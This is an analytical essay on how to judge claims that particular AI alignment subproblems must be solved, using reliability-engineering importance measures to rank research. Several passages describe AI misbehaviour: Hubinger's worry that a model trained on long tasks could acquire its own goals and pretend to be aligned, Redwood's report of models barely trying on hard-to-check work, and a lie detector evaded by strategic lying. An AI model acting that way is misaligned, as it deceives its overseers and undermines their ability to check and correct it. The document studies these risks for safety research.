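- Some people think alignment depends on better methods in philosophy. Wentworth estimates that 60 to 80 per cent of philosophy consists of working out exactly what our concepts mean.

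To conclude from these examples that the problem must be solved, he also needs the premise that plans without this bottleneck fail for other reasons. He rejects several such plans. Trial and error, he argues, can't fix a problem that nobody notices. He compares people who hand alignment research over to AI to a client who asks an expert for seven perpendicular red lines, some in green ink, because the client's ignorance limits the result more than the expert's skill does.

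Another plan, which Wentworth calls alignment by default, relies on networks learning human concepts by themselves, so that ordinary rewards and some trial and error are enough. He gave this about a 10 per cent chance of working. If it worked, it would be a bypass, because the network would have the right concepts without anyone understanding how. So by his own estimate, there is at least a 10 per cent chance that people don't need to understand abstraction.

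The reversal fails here, as it did for ontology identification, because developers may never learn how their AI represents the concepts it acts on.

Wentworth's *The Plan − 2025 Update* (2025) still describes abstraction as the most robust bottleneck for plans that are "not-otherwise-doomed". It lists several unsolved problems, including how to derive high-level laws from low-level physics and how networks come to represent the structure of their environment. One reader doubted that the theory would cover the concepts people care about most, such as love and humour, because these may depend on how human minds happen to work. If so, understanding natural abstractions would not be enough to align an AI, even if it were necessary.

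### When recurrence is evidence

Suppose ten agendas all need to solve some problem X. If every route to alignment requires X, this was bound to happen. Otherwise, how surprising it is depends on how the agendas are related. The numbers below are only illustrative.

| How the agendas are related | Chance that all ten need X, if X is not required on every route | Evidence that X is required |
|---|---|---|
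| Each has a separate one in two chance of needing X | 1 in 1,024 | 1,024 to 1 |
| All share one assumption, which has a one in two chance of making them need X | 1 in 2 | 2 to 1 |
| The analyst discards every agenda that doesn't need X | Certain | None |

Wentworth's evidence falls between these cases. His examples come from different fields, but the people working on agency and on philosophical method both think that safety depends on making confusing concepts precise. People who reject this assumption tend to favour trial and error or help from AI, which are the plans he sets aside. He may have good reasons for doing so, but the case for necessity then depends more on those reasons than on how many agendas get stuck.

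Soares's survey found that most agendas left out the sharp left turn, not that they all got stuck on it, so it isn't evidence that the same problem recurs across agendas. He thought a handful of researchers were attacking the problem, but he noted that MIRI had funded, or offered to fund, nearly all of them, so they were hardly an independent sample.

Christiano made a related objection. He would have taken the turn more seriously if researchers had examined many plausible strategies, seen them fail, and introduced the idea to explain what the failures had in common. But he thought existing strategies failed for more basic reasons that people could describe, such as deceptive models or human judges an AI could exploit.

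Wentworth thought this approach ignored useful evidence. Researchers often sense that several failures are similar before they can say exactly how, and turning that intuition into a precise problem may be the hardest part of the work. He also feared that researchers who fixed only the failures they could describe would miss others they didn't know about.

Christiano answered with an analogy to a cryptographer trying to stop attacks in which someone secretly relays messages between two parties. A sceptic complains that this work misses the real difficulty, which is that security is hard. The sceptic may be right, but has given the cryptographer nothing to work on. Christiano was happy to look for deeper patterns if people could point to them in particular cases.

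Intuition may be a good way to find a candidate problem, but testing whether it must be solved takes the kind of detail Christiano asked for. Unless researchers can describe what failure would look like in a particular plan, they can't tell whether another plan avoids it.

### Does a theory of agency have to come first?

Wentworth's original *The Plan* began with sorting out what he called our fundamental confusions about agency. We don't know, for example, whether a bacterium has goals, or how to tell whether one agent is trying to help another. He argued that engineers can improve something by trial and error only if they can recognise an improvement, and that nobody can yet recognise real progress on alignment because the available measures will stop working on new kinds of system. A measure that keeps working requires an understanding of agents and goals, so he concluded that the theory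 has to come first. He compared the alternative to engineers improving a glider's range, which will never get it to the Moon.

His own attempt to find a model of the world inside a simulated bacterium shows how confusing these concepts are. He looked for a simple probabilistic model in the equations that describe how *E. coli* responds to chemicals, but his definition was too loose for him to identify one reliably.

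The argument for necessity depends on the premise that no existing measure of alignment is good enough to guide trial and error. This may be true for superintelligence and false for a supervised research assistant. Similarly, Wentworth says that people built medieval castles without the new science they later needed for skyscrapers. Steam engines also pumped water out of mines for about a century before anyone worked out the theory of heat engines. But their builders could learn from failures, because a burst boiler didn't end the project. The case for theory is therefore strongest where one serious failure would leave no chance to try again.

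*The Plan* itself mentions that training AI to imitate people working on alignment for a very long time might bypass the problem. Wentworth knew of no probably fatal flaw in this approach. The imitated researchers might still need a theory of agency, but nobody would need one beforehand. The reversal is also weak, because parents raise considerate children without being able to define a goal.

### Do philosophical problems have to be solved first?

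*We won’t solve post-alignment problems by doing research*, an essay revised in March 2026, concerns problems that would remain even if AI did what people wanted. They include the welfare of animals and AIs, and the risk that humanity is making a serious moral mistake. The essay argues that getting even one of these problems wrong could be catastrophic. It also argues that ordinary research is very unlikely to settle them all within a decade, because some comparable philosophical questions have seen little progress in 300 years. It favors a pause in AI development but expresses doubts about whether a pause is achievable or would help.

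The claim that people need answers *before* superintelligence also requires that they be unable to correct their mistakes afterwards. Otherwise, they could postpone the questions. Soares favours a version of postponement. He thinks aiming an AI at anything is harder than deciding where to aim it, and he would give the first powerful systems limited tasks that end the immediate danger. A more reliable process could decide the larger questions later.

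AI might also answer the questions. One commenter argued that a superintelligence with good enough values would probably solve the remaining problems itself. The essay's author replied that "alignment" has two meanings. An AI that works out what is ethical and acts on it might solve the problems, but nearly everyone is trying to build an AI that does what people want, and that AI might not solve them. The author also doubts that people could train an AI to be good enough at philosophy, because experts can tell Kant's work from a student's but may be unable to judge whether Kant's is better than Hume's. AI will probably become good at AI research before it becomes good at philosophy, so superintelligence could arrive before the questions are answered.

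As with extrapolated volition, the result of the reversal test depends on the goal. Building an AI that is safe with unlimited power would require most of the answers, or at least a way to make the AI find them, but an AI that leaves people in charge needn't contain any. People might still have to find the answers eventually, but this is a weaker claim than saying alignment depends on them.

### Is the hard part still ahead?

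In *Alignment remains a hard, unsolved problem* (November 2025), Hubinger, who works at Anthropic, considered most language models of the time fairly well aligned but thought they had not yet met the hardest tests. People could still read and judge what a model had done, but they will lose that check when models do things too complicated for them to follow.

His greatest worry about inner alignment was training on long tasks in the real world, such as running a company. Such tasks reward gaining resources and influence. With enough of this training, a model might develop long-term goals of its own and pretend to be aligned to protect them. Training that judges only results would then put no pressure on the model to change those goals. In early 2024 he had put the chance that this would be catastrophic at 20–25 per cent. He had lowered his estimate for misalignment arising from text prediction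 alone from 5–10 per cent to 1–5 per cent.

Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, also singles out oversight. In *Alignment is not solved*, he calls supervising models whose actions people no longer understand "the hard problem of alignment". His team spent much of 2025 on tasks that are hard to judge and made little progress. Ryan Greenblatt of Redwood Research, which studies safeguards for untrusted AI, likewise expects many methods to fail once models far exceed human ability, according to Transformer's *No, alignment isn't solved*.

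Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* (2026) disputes the favourable view of existing models. It reports that these models often seem to barely try on conceptual and writing tasks that are very hard to check. If so, a mild form of the oversight problem already exists, and researchers can study it without waiting for superintelligence.

This agreement is some evidence that oversight matters on many routes, but Hubinger and Leike work at the same company, and all three expect developers to train AI largely by judging what it does. Restricting AI to work that people can check would again be a partial bypass. Strict external limits on what an AI can do might also reduce the need to understand its actions. There is also no obvious reversal, because a superintelligence could be aligned even if people could not check its work.

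Hubinger supports using AI to do much of the research on the hard parts, but he thinks people should still work on them now. Some of the same problems may arise in aligning the AI that does the research. People who have never worked on these problems will find it hard to tell whether its answers are any good, and they may have little time left when the answers arrive. These are good reasons to start early, even if a route that avoids the hard parts turns up later.

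## Last step: decide what to work on when necessity is uncertain

For most of the disputed subproblems, nobody has found either a reversal or a working bypass, so researchers have to choose what to work on without knowing what is required. Even knowing that wouldn't settle the choice. A traveller to the island needs a passport, but if the passport office hardly ever refuses anyone, the traveller may do better to spend the afternoon looking for a ferry ticket, even though the ticket isn't required.

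### Probabilities on the graph

Take the graph with two routes to the goal, {A, B} and {A, C, D}. Suppose that researchers have a 0.5 chance of solving A in time, 0.2 for B, 0.4 for C and 0.5 for D, and that the four outcomes are independent. They solve both C and D with probability 0.4 × 0.5 = 0.2. The chance that they solve B, or C and D, or all three is 1 − 0.8 × 0.8 = 0.36. They also need A, so they reach the goal with probability

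0.5 × 0.36 = 0.18.

Engineers have a standard way to compare the parts of such a system, which Z. W. Birnbaum proposed in 1969. Rausand, in *Component Importance*, defines a part's *Birnbaum importance* as the rate at which the whole system's chance of working rises with that part's chance, while the other parts stay the same. It equals

P(success if the part works) − P(success if the part fails).

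If researchers solve B, they reach the goal whenever they also solve A, which has probability 0.5. If they don't solve B, they need to solve A, C and D, which has probability 0.1. B's importance is the difference between these probabilities, 0.40. This is also the probability that solving B determines whether they reach the goal, because B matters only when they solve A but not both C and D.

| Subproblem | Chance of solving it | Importance | Gain in overall success if solved for certain | Importance once E exists |
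|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | 0.36 | 0.18 | 0.342 |
| B | 0.2 | 0.40 | 0.32 | 0.38 |
| C | 0.4 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0.19 |
| D | 0.5 | 0.16 | 0.08 | 0.152 |
| E | 0.05 | – | – | 0.82 |

Raising B's chance by one percentage point adds 0.40 points to the overall chance of success, while raising A's adds only 0.36. B therefore matters more, even though A is the only part that every route requires, because solving A helps little when researchers will probably fail at all the other parts. If progress raises B's chance above 0.25, A becomes more important.

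Now suppose someone thinks of E, which would reach the goal by itself but has only a 0.05 chance of working. The overall chance of success rises to 1 − 0.82 × 0.95 = 0.221, and A is no longer required on every route. A bypass like E can refute a claim of necessity but hardly change what is worth working on. Here, A's importance falls only from 0.36 to 0.342, because E has a 0.95 chance of failing, and if it fails, A matters as much as before.

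Rausand also derives two rules of thumb. When a plan needs all of its parts, the weakest part has the highest importance, which is why C ranks above D. When any one part is enough, the strongest part has the highest importance. People who want to improve their odds should therefore look for the weak point within a route, but when choosing between similar routes they should usually favour the more promising one.

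### What independence hides

These figures assume that success on each subproblem is independent of success on the others. Rausand warns that the standard definition of Birnbaum importance doesn't apply when parts can fail from a common cause. Suppose that B works in exactly the same circumstances as C and D together, perhaps because both approaches rely on AIs having human-like concepts. The second route then adds nothing, and the overall chance of success is 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10. If the two approaches never work in the same circumstances, the overall chance is 0.5 × 0.4 = 0.20, even though the individual probabilities are the same.

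*AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (Dung and Mai, 2025) gives a more extreme example. Ten safeguards that each fail one time in ten will all fail together one time in ten billion if their failures are independent, but one time in ten if they all fail under the same conditions.

Dung and Mai then judged seven alignment techniques against seven conditions that might defeat them, such as a sudden jump in capabilities or deception that emerges early in training. The three techniques that are easiest to adopt (training on human feedback, training on AI feedback, and having weaker supervisors train stronger models) are all vulnerable to the same five conditions. Six of the seven techniques could fail if a model generalises badly from its alignment training. Debate and representation engineering complement each other much better, because bad generalisation is the only one of the seven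 conditions that clearly threatens both.

The table records the two researchers' judgements, not measurements, and they call the analysis exploratory. It shows that techniques *could* fail together, but not how often they would. Still, their advice to favour techniques with unusual weaknesses follows from arithmetic. If a developer's existing safeguard fails 10 per cent of the time, adding one that fails independently 30 per cent of the time cuts the chance of joint failure to 3 per cent. Adding one that fails only 10 per cent of the time, but always together with the first, leaves that chance at 10 per cent.

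### Cost and time

Importance is the value of a one-point improvement, regardless of how hard it is to get. E has by far the highest importance, 0.82, because it doesn't depend on the other parts. But if nobody knows how to begin, a year of work might raise its chance of success by only a tenth of a point, which adds 0.08 points overall.

Suppose that, in the graph without E, a year of work would raise B's chance by 5 points and D's by 15. Working on B then adds 5 × 0.40 = 2.0 points to the overall chance of success, and working on D adds 15 × 0.16 = 2.4. D is the best choice even though it has the lowest importance.

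These estimates of progress are the least reliable numbers in the calculation. Owen Cotton-Barratt points out that research questions are often one-off problems that don't resemble anything whose difficulty we know. If a problem's difficulty could equally well be of any order of magnitude, each doubling of the total effort adds about the same chance of solving it. A little extra work then raises the chance of a solution ten times as much for a problem that has received one year of effort as for one that has received ten. This favours neglected problems, as long as they are also important. It also seems sensible to follow Rausand's advice for machines, which is to begin with rough estimates, calculate the importance of each part, and refine only the numbers that matter most.

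The order of the work also matters. In *Research as a Stochastic Decision Process*, Jacob Steinhardt argues that researchers on projects with several uncertain steps tend to begin with the easiest step when they should begin with the most informative. Suppose a team is committed to the route {A, B}, and each part takes a year to test. If the team starts with B, it has a 0.2 chance of needing the second year, so it expects to spend 1.2 years. If it starts with A, that chance is 0.5, so it expects to spend 1.5 years. But if A takes only three months to test, starting with A takes 0.75 years on average and starting with B takes 1.05. The best part to start with is the one with the highest chance of failure per month of work, which isn't always the hardest.

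A quick test can be worth more than a year of direct work. In the choice between B and D, suppose that a team can first learn whether C will succeed. If it will, a year on D adds 6 points to the overall chance of success. If it won't, D is useless, but a year on B adds 2.5. On average the team gains

0.4 × 6 + 0.6 × 2.5 = 3.9 points,

compared with 2.4 without the test.

Failing to solve a problem is also evidence that it can't be solved. Suppose there is a 50 per cent chance that a problem can be solved, and that if it can, a solution takes five years on average and is equally likely to come in any month until it is found. After five years without a solution, the chance that the problem can be solved has fallen from 50 to about 27 per cent.

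### When part of a solution is worth something

So far this report has treated each subproblem as either solved or unsolved, but many can be partly solved. Engineers have the same difficulty with machines that can run at reduced power, and *Operation comfort vs. the importance of system components* (Szajowski and Średnicka, 2021) presents importance measures for systems with more than two states. To use such a measure, an analyst has to know how much each degree of success is worth, which varies between problems. Fitting seat belts in nine-tenths of a city's cars saves many lives, but nobody can cross a river on a bridge that is nine-tenths built.

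Interpretability could be like either. Robert Wiblin, who interviewed Nanda in 2025, summarises the hope as detecting 90 per cent of a model's concepts 90 per cent of the time, with other techniques filling the gaps. Such a tool would detect a given concept with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. If a dangerous plan involved three concepts, detecting any one was enough to raise the alarm, and the misses were independent, the tool would catch the plan more than 99 per cent of the time. But if the plan used only concepts from the 10 per cent that the tool can't detect, running the tool again would never help.

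A partial solution may also be enough for one goal and not another. In *Interpretability Will Not Reliably Find Deceptive AI*, Nanda argues that interpretability would be worth the investment even if it helped only with systems that precede superintelligence. Someone whose only goal is an AI that is safe with unlimited power would value that benefit much less.

### The dispute over incremental work

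Researchers also disagree about how the field as a whole should answer this question. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* explained why Nanda's team had moved away from complete reverse-engineering. In response, Richard Ngo, who had worked at DeepMind and OpenAI, commented that much of the field no longer even aspired to solve misalignment and that "everyone sure seems to have given up". His examples of such work included tests of dangerous capabilities, alarming demonstrations, safety cases and legislation. He also doubted that researchers can say in advance how a major discovery will be useful, just as Newton could hardly have predicted what people would do with mechanics.

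Rohin Shah replied that many people believe incremental work can greatly reduce the risk, and that the vast majority of progress in the world happens this way. He listed methods such as monitoring a model's written reasoning and controlling untrusted AIs. He argued that any of them might make the difference between catastrophe and safety, though people might not know in advance that they had succeeded. Another commenter, apparently Nanda, didn't expect anything to "solve" alignment but thought incremental work could still greatly reduce the risk.

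Ngo then separated two complaints he had run together, one about work that mainly serves to persuade politicians and company leaders, and the other about engineering that makes models more aligned without explaining why it works. He wanted more science, meaning work that might reveal something fundamental about intelligence and that would let people know beforehand whether it would succeed. He said he did not believe that everyone will die without a deep theory of intelligence, and he put the chance of catastrophe below 50 per cent. So neither he nor Shah claimed that every route requires such a theory.

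Shah and Ngo disagree about whether partial successes reliably add up. Ten improvements that each remove a tenth of the remaining risk would remove about 65 per cent of the original risk. But if each is equally likely to remove or add a tenth, the expected reduction is zero. Shah accepts that any line of work might backfire but expects incremental work as a whole to reduce the risk substantially. Ngo is unsure whether much of it helps or harms, and thinks relying on it means relying on luck.

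Shah found Ngo's combination of views odd. Shah expects the chance of success in a complicated situation to follow an S-shaped logistic curve, on which improvements matter most in the middle. A small improvement raises the chance of success about 13 times as much when that chance is 50 per cent as when it is 2 per cent. Someone who thinks we are near the middle should therefore expect many kinds of engineering to help. Shah mentioned one exception, in which there is a 70 per cent chance that things will almost certainly go well whatever we do, and a 30 per cent chance that they will almost certainly go badly. The overall odds would then look moderate, but small improvements would achieve almost nothing. He thought few people held this view of the odds.

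In *What just happened?* (2026), Ngo gives historical reasons for doubting that safety work always helps. He argues that alignment researchers at OpenAI, DeepMind and Anthropic did much of the work that turned language models into popular products, and so sped up the development of dangerous AI. They often justified this by saying that some other input, such as hardware, would limit progress anyway. Ngo calls this a "bottleneck of the gaps", because the supposed limit was always an input that no safety researcher had yet decided to speed up. Christiano has argued that training on human feedback made little difference to ChatGPT's effect. Ngo replies that OpenAI's raters preferred a model trained on human feedback to a model over 100 times larger that had only learned from examples.

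Side effects like these can reverse a ranking based on Birnbaum importance, which holds the other parts' chances fixed. Suppose a project raises B's chance from 0.20 to 0.25 but also speeds up AI, leaving less time for A and lowering its chance from 0.50 to 0.45. The overall chance of success is then 0.45 × 0.40 = 0.18, the same as before.

Ngo's history is good evidence that side effects can be large, but much weaker evidence that they cancel the benefits. He says he isn't confident that speeding up AI was bad for the world. Scientific work isn't obviously safer, since curiosity has also driven much of the progress in AI, as another commenter observed.

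The record since then slightly favours the incremental side. *Have we already lost?*, a series of posts from April 2026, reports that none of the ambitious agendas it considers, including ARC's, had been a major success. It also describes the state of improvised, empirical alignment as "a fair bit better than expected". But an ambitious agenda may produce little until it is nearly finished, and the empirical methods have mostly been used on models that people can still supervise. *How hard a problem is alignment?* guesses that the field has done 10 to 20 per cent of the work, and identifies the unknown difficulty of the rest as a major source of disagreement.

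Shah's assumption seems reasonable for a supervised research assistant, but much less secure for a superintelligence that could exploit any remaining weakness. The field can also fund both kinds of work. Nanda's team thinks some researchers should follow their curiosity, although it expects that too many already do. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* raises the opposite worry, that researchers who judge every project by a practical measure will keep whatever scores well and lose the work that produces understanding.

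### A checklist for claims of necessity

Someone who hears that a subproblem must be solved can ask:

1. What is the goal, which systems does it cover, and does the claim assume the worst case?
2. Does the claim concern one plan or every possible plan?
3. If it concerns every plan, can anyone turn an arbitrary solution to the goal into a solution to the subproblem?
4. Who has looked for a bypass, and which assumption rules out the best one they found?
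5. How much would a partial solution help?
6. What would another year of work add, after allowing for its side effects and for failures it shares with other approaches?

Only the first four questions concern necessity. The answers to the other two can justify years of work on a subproblem even if it turns out not to be necessary.

One sign that the judgement has gone wrong is that nobody can name a result that would change it. Ngo recommends that people state in advance the beliefs their decisions depend on, and admit it when events disprove them. Nanda's team sets a time limit on exploratory work and advises against extending it more than once unless the ideas have proved useful on a measurable task.

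Another is a score that improves without anyone being able to say what the improvement means for safety. Nanda's team gives the example of a lie detector that catches only explicit admissions, such as "I should lie now". It would score very well on a test full of such admissions but miss a model that lied strategically.

It is also a bad sign if the supposed bottleneck is always the problem that the speaker's team, employer or funder already wanted to work on. Ngo suggests choosing as though many other people will make the same choice. A project may fail that test if it looks good only because everyone else is doing something different, or if it would be harmful for the whole field to copy it.
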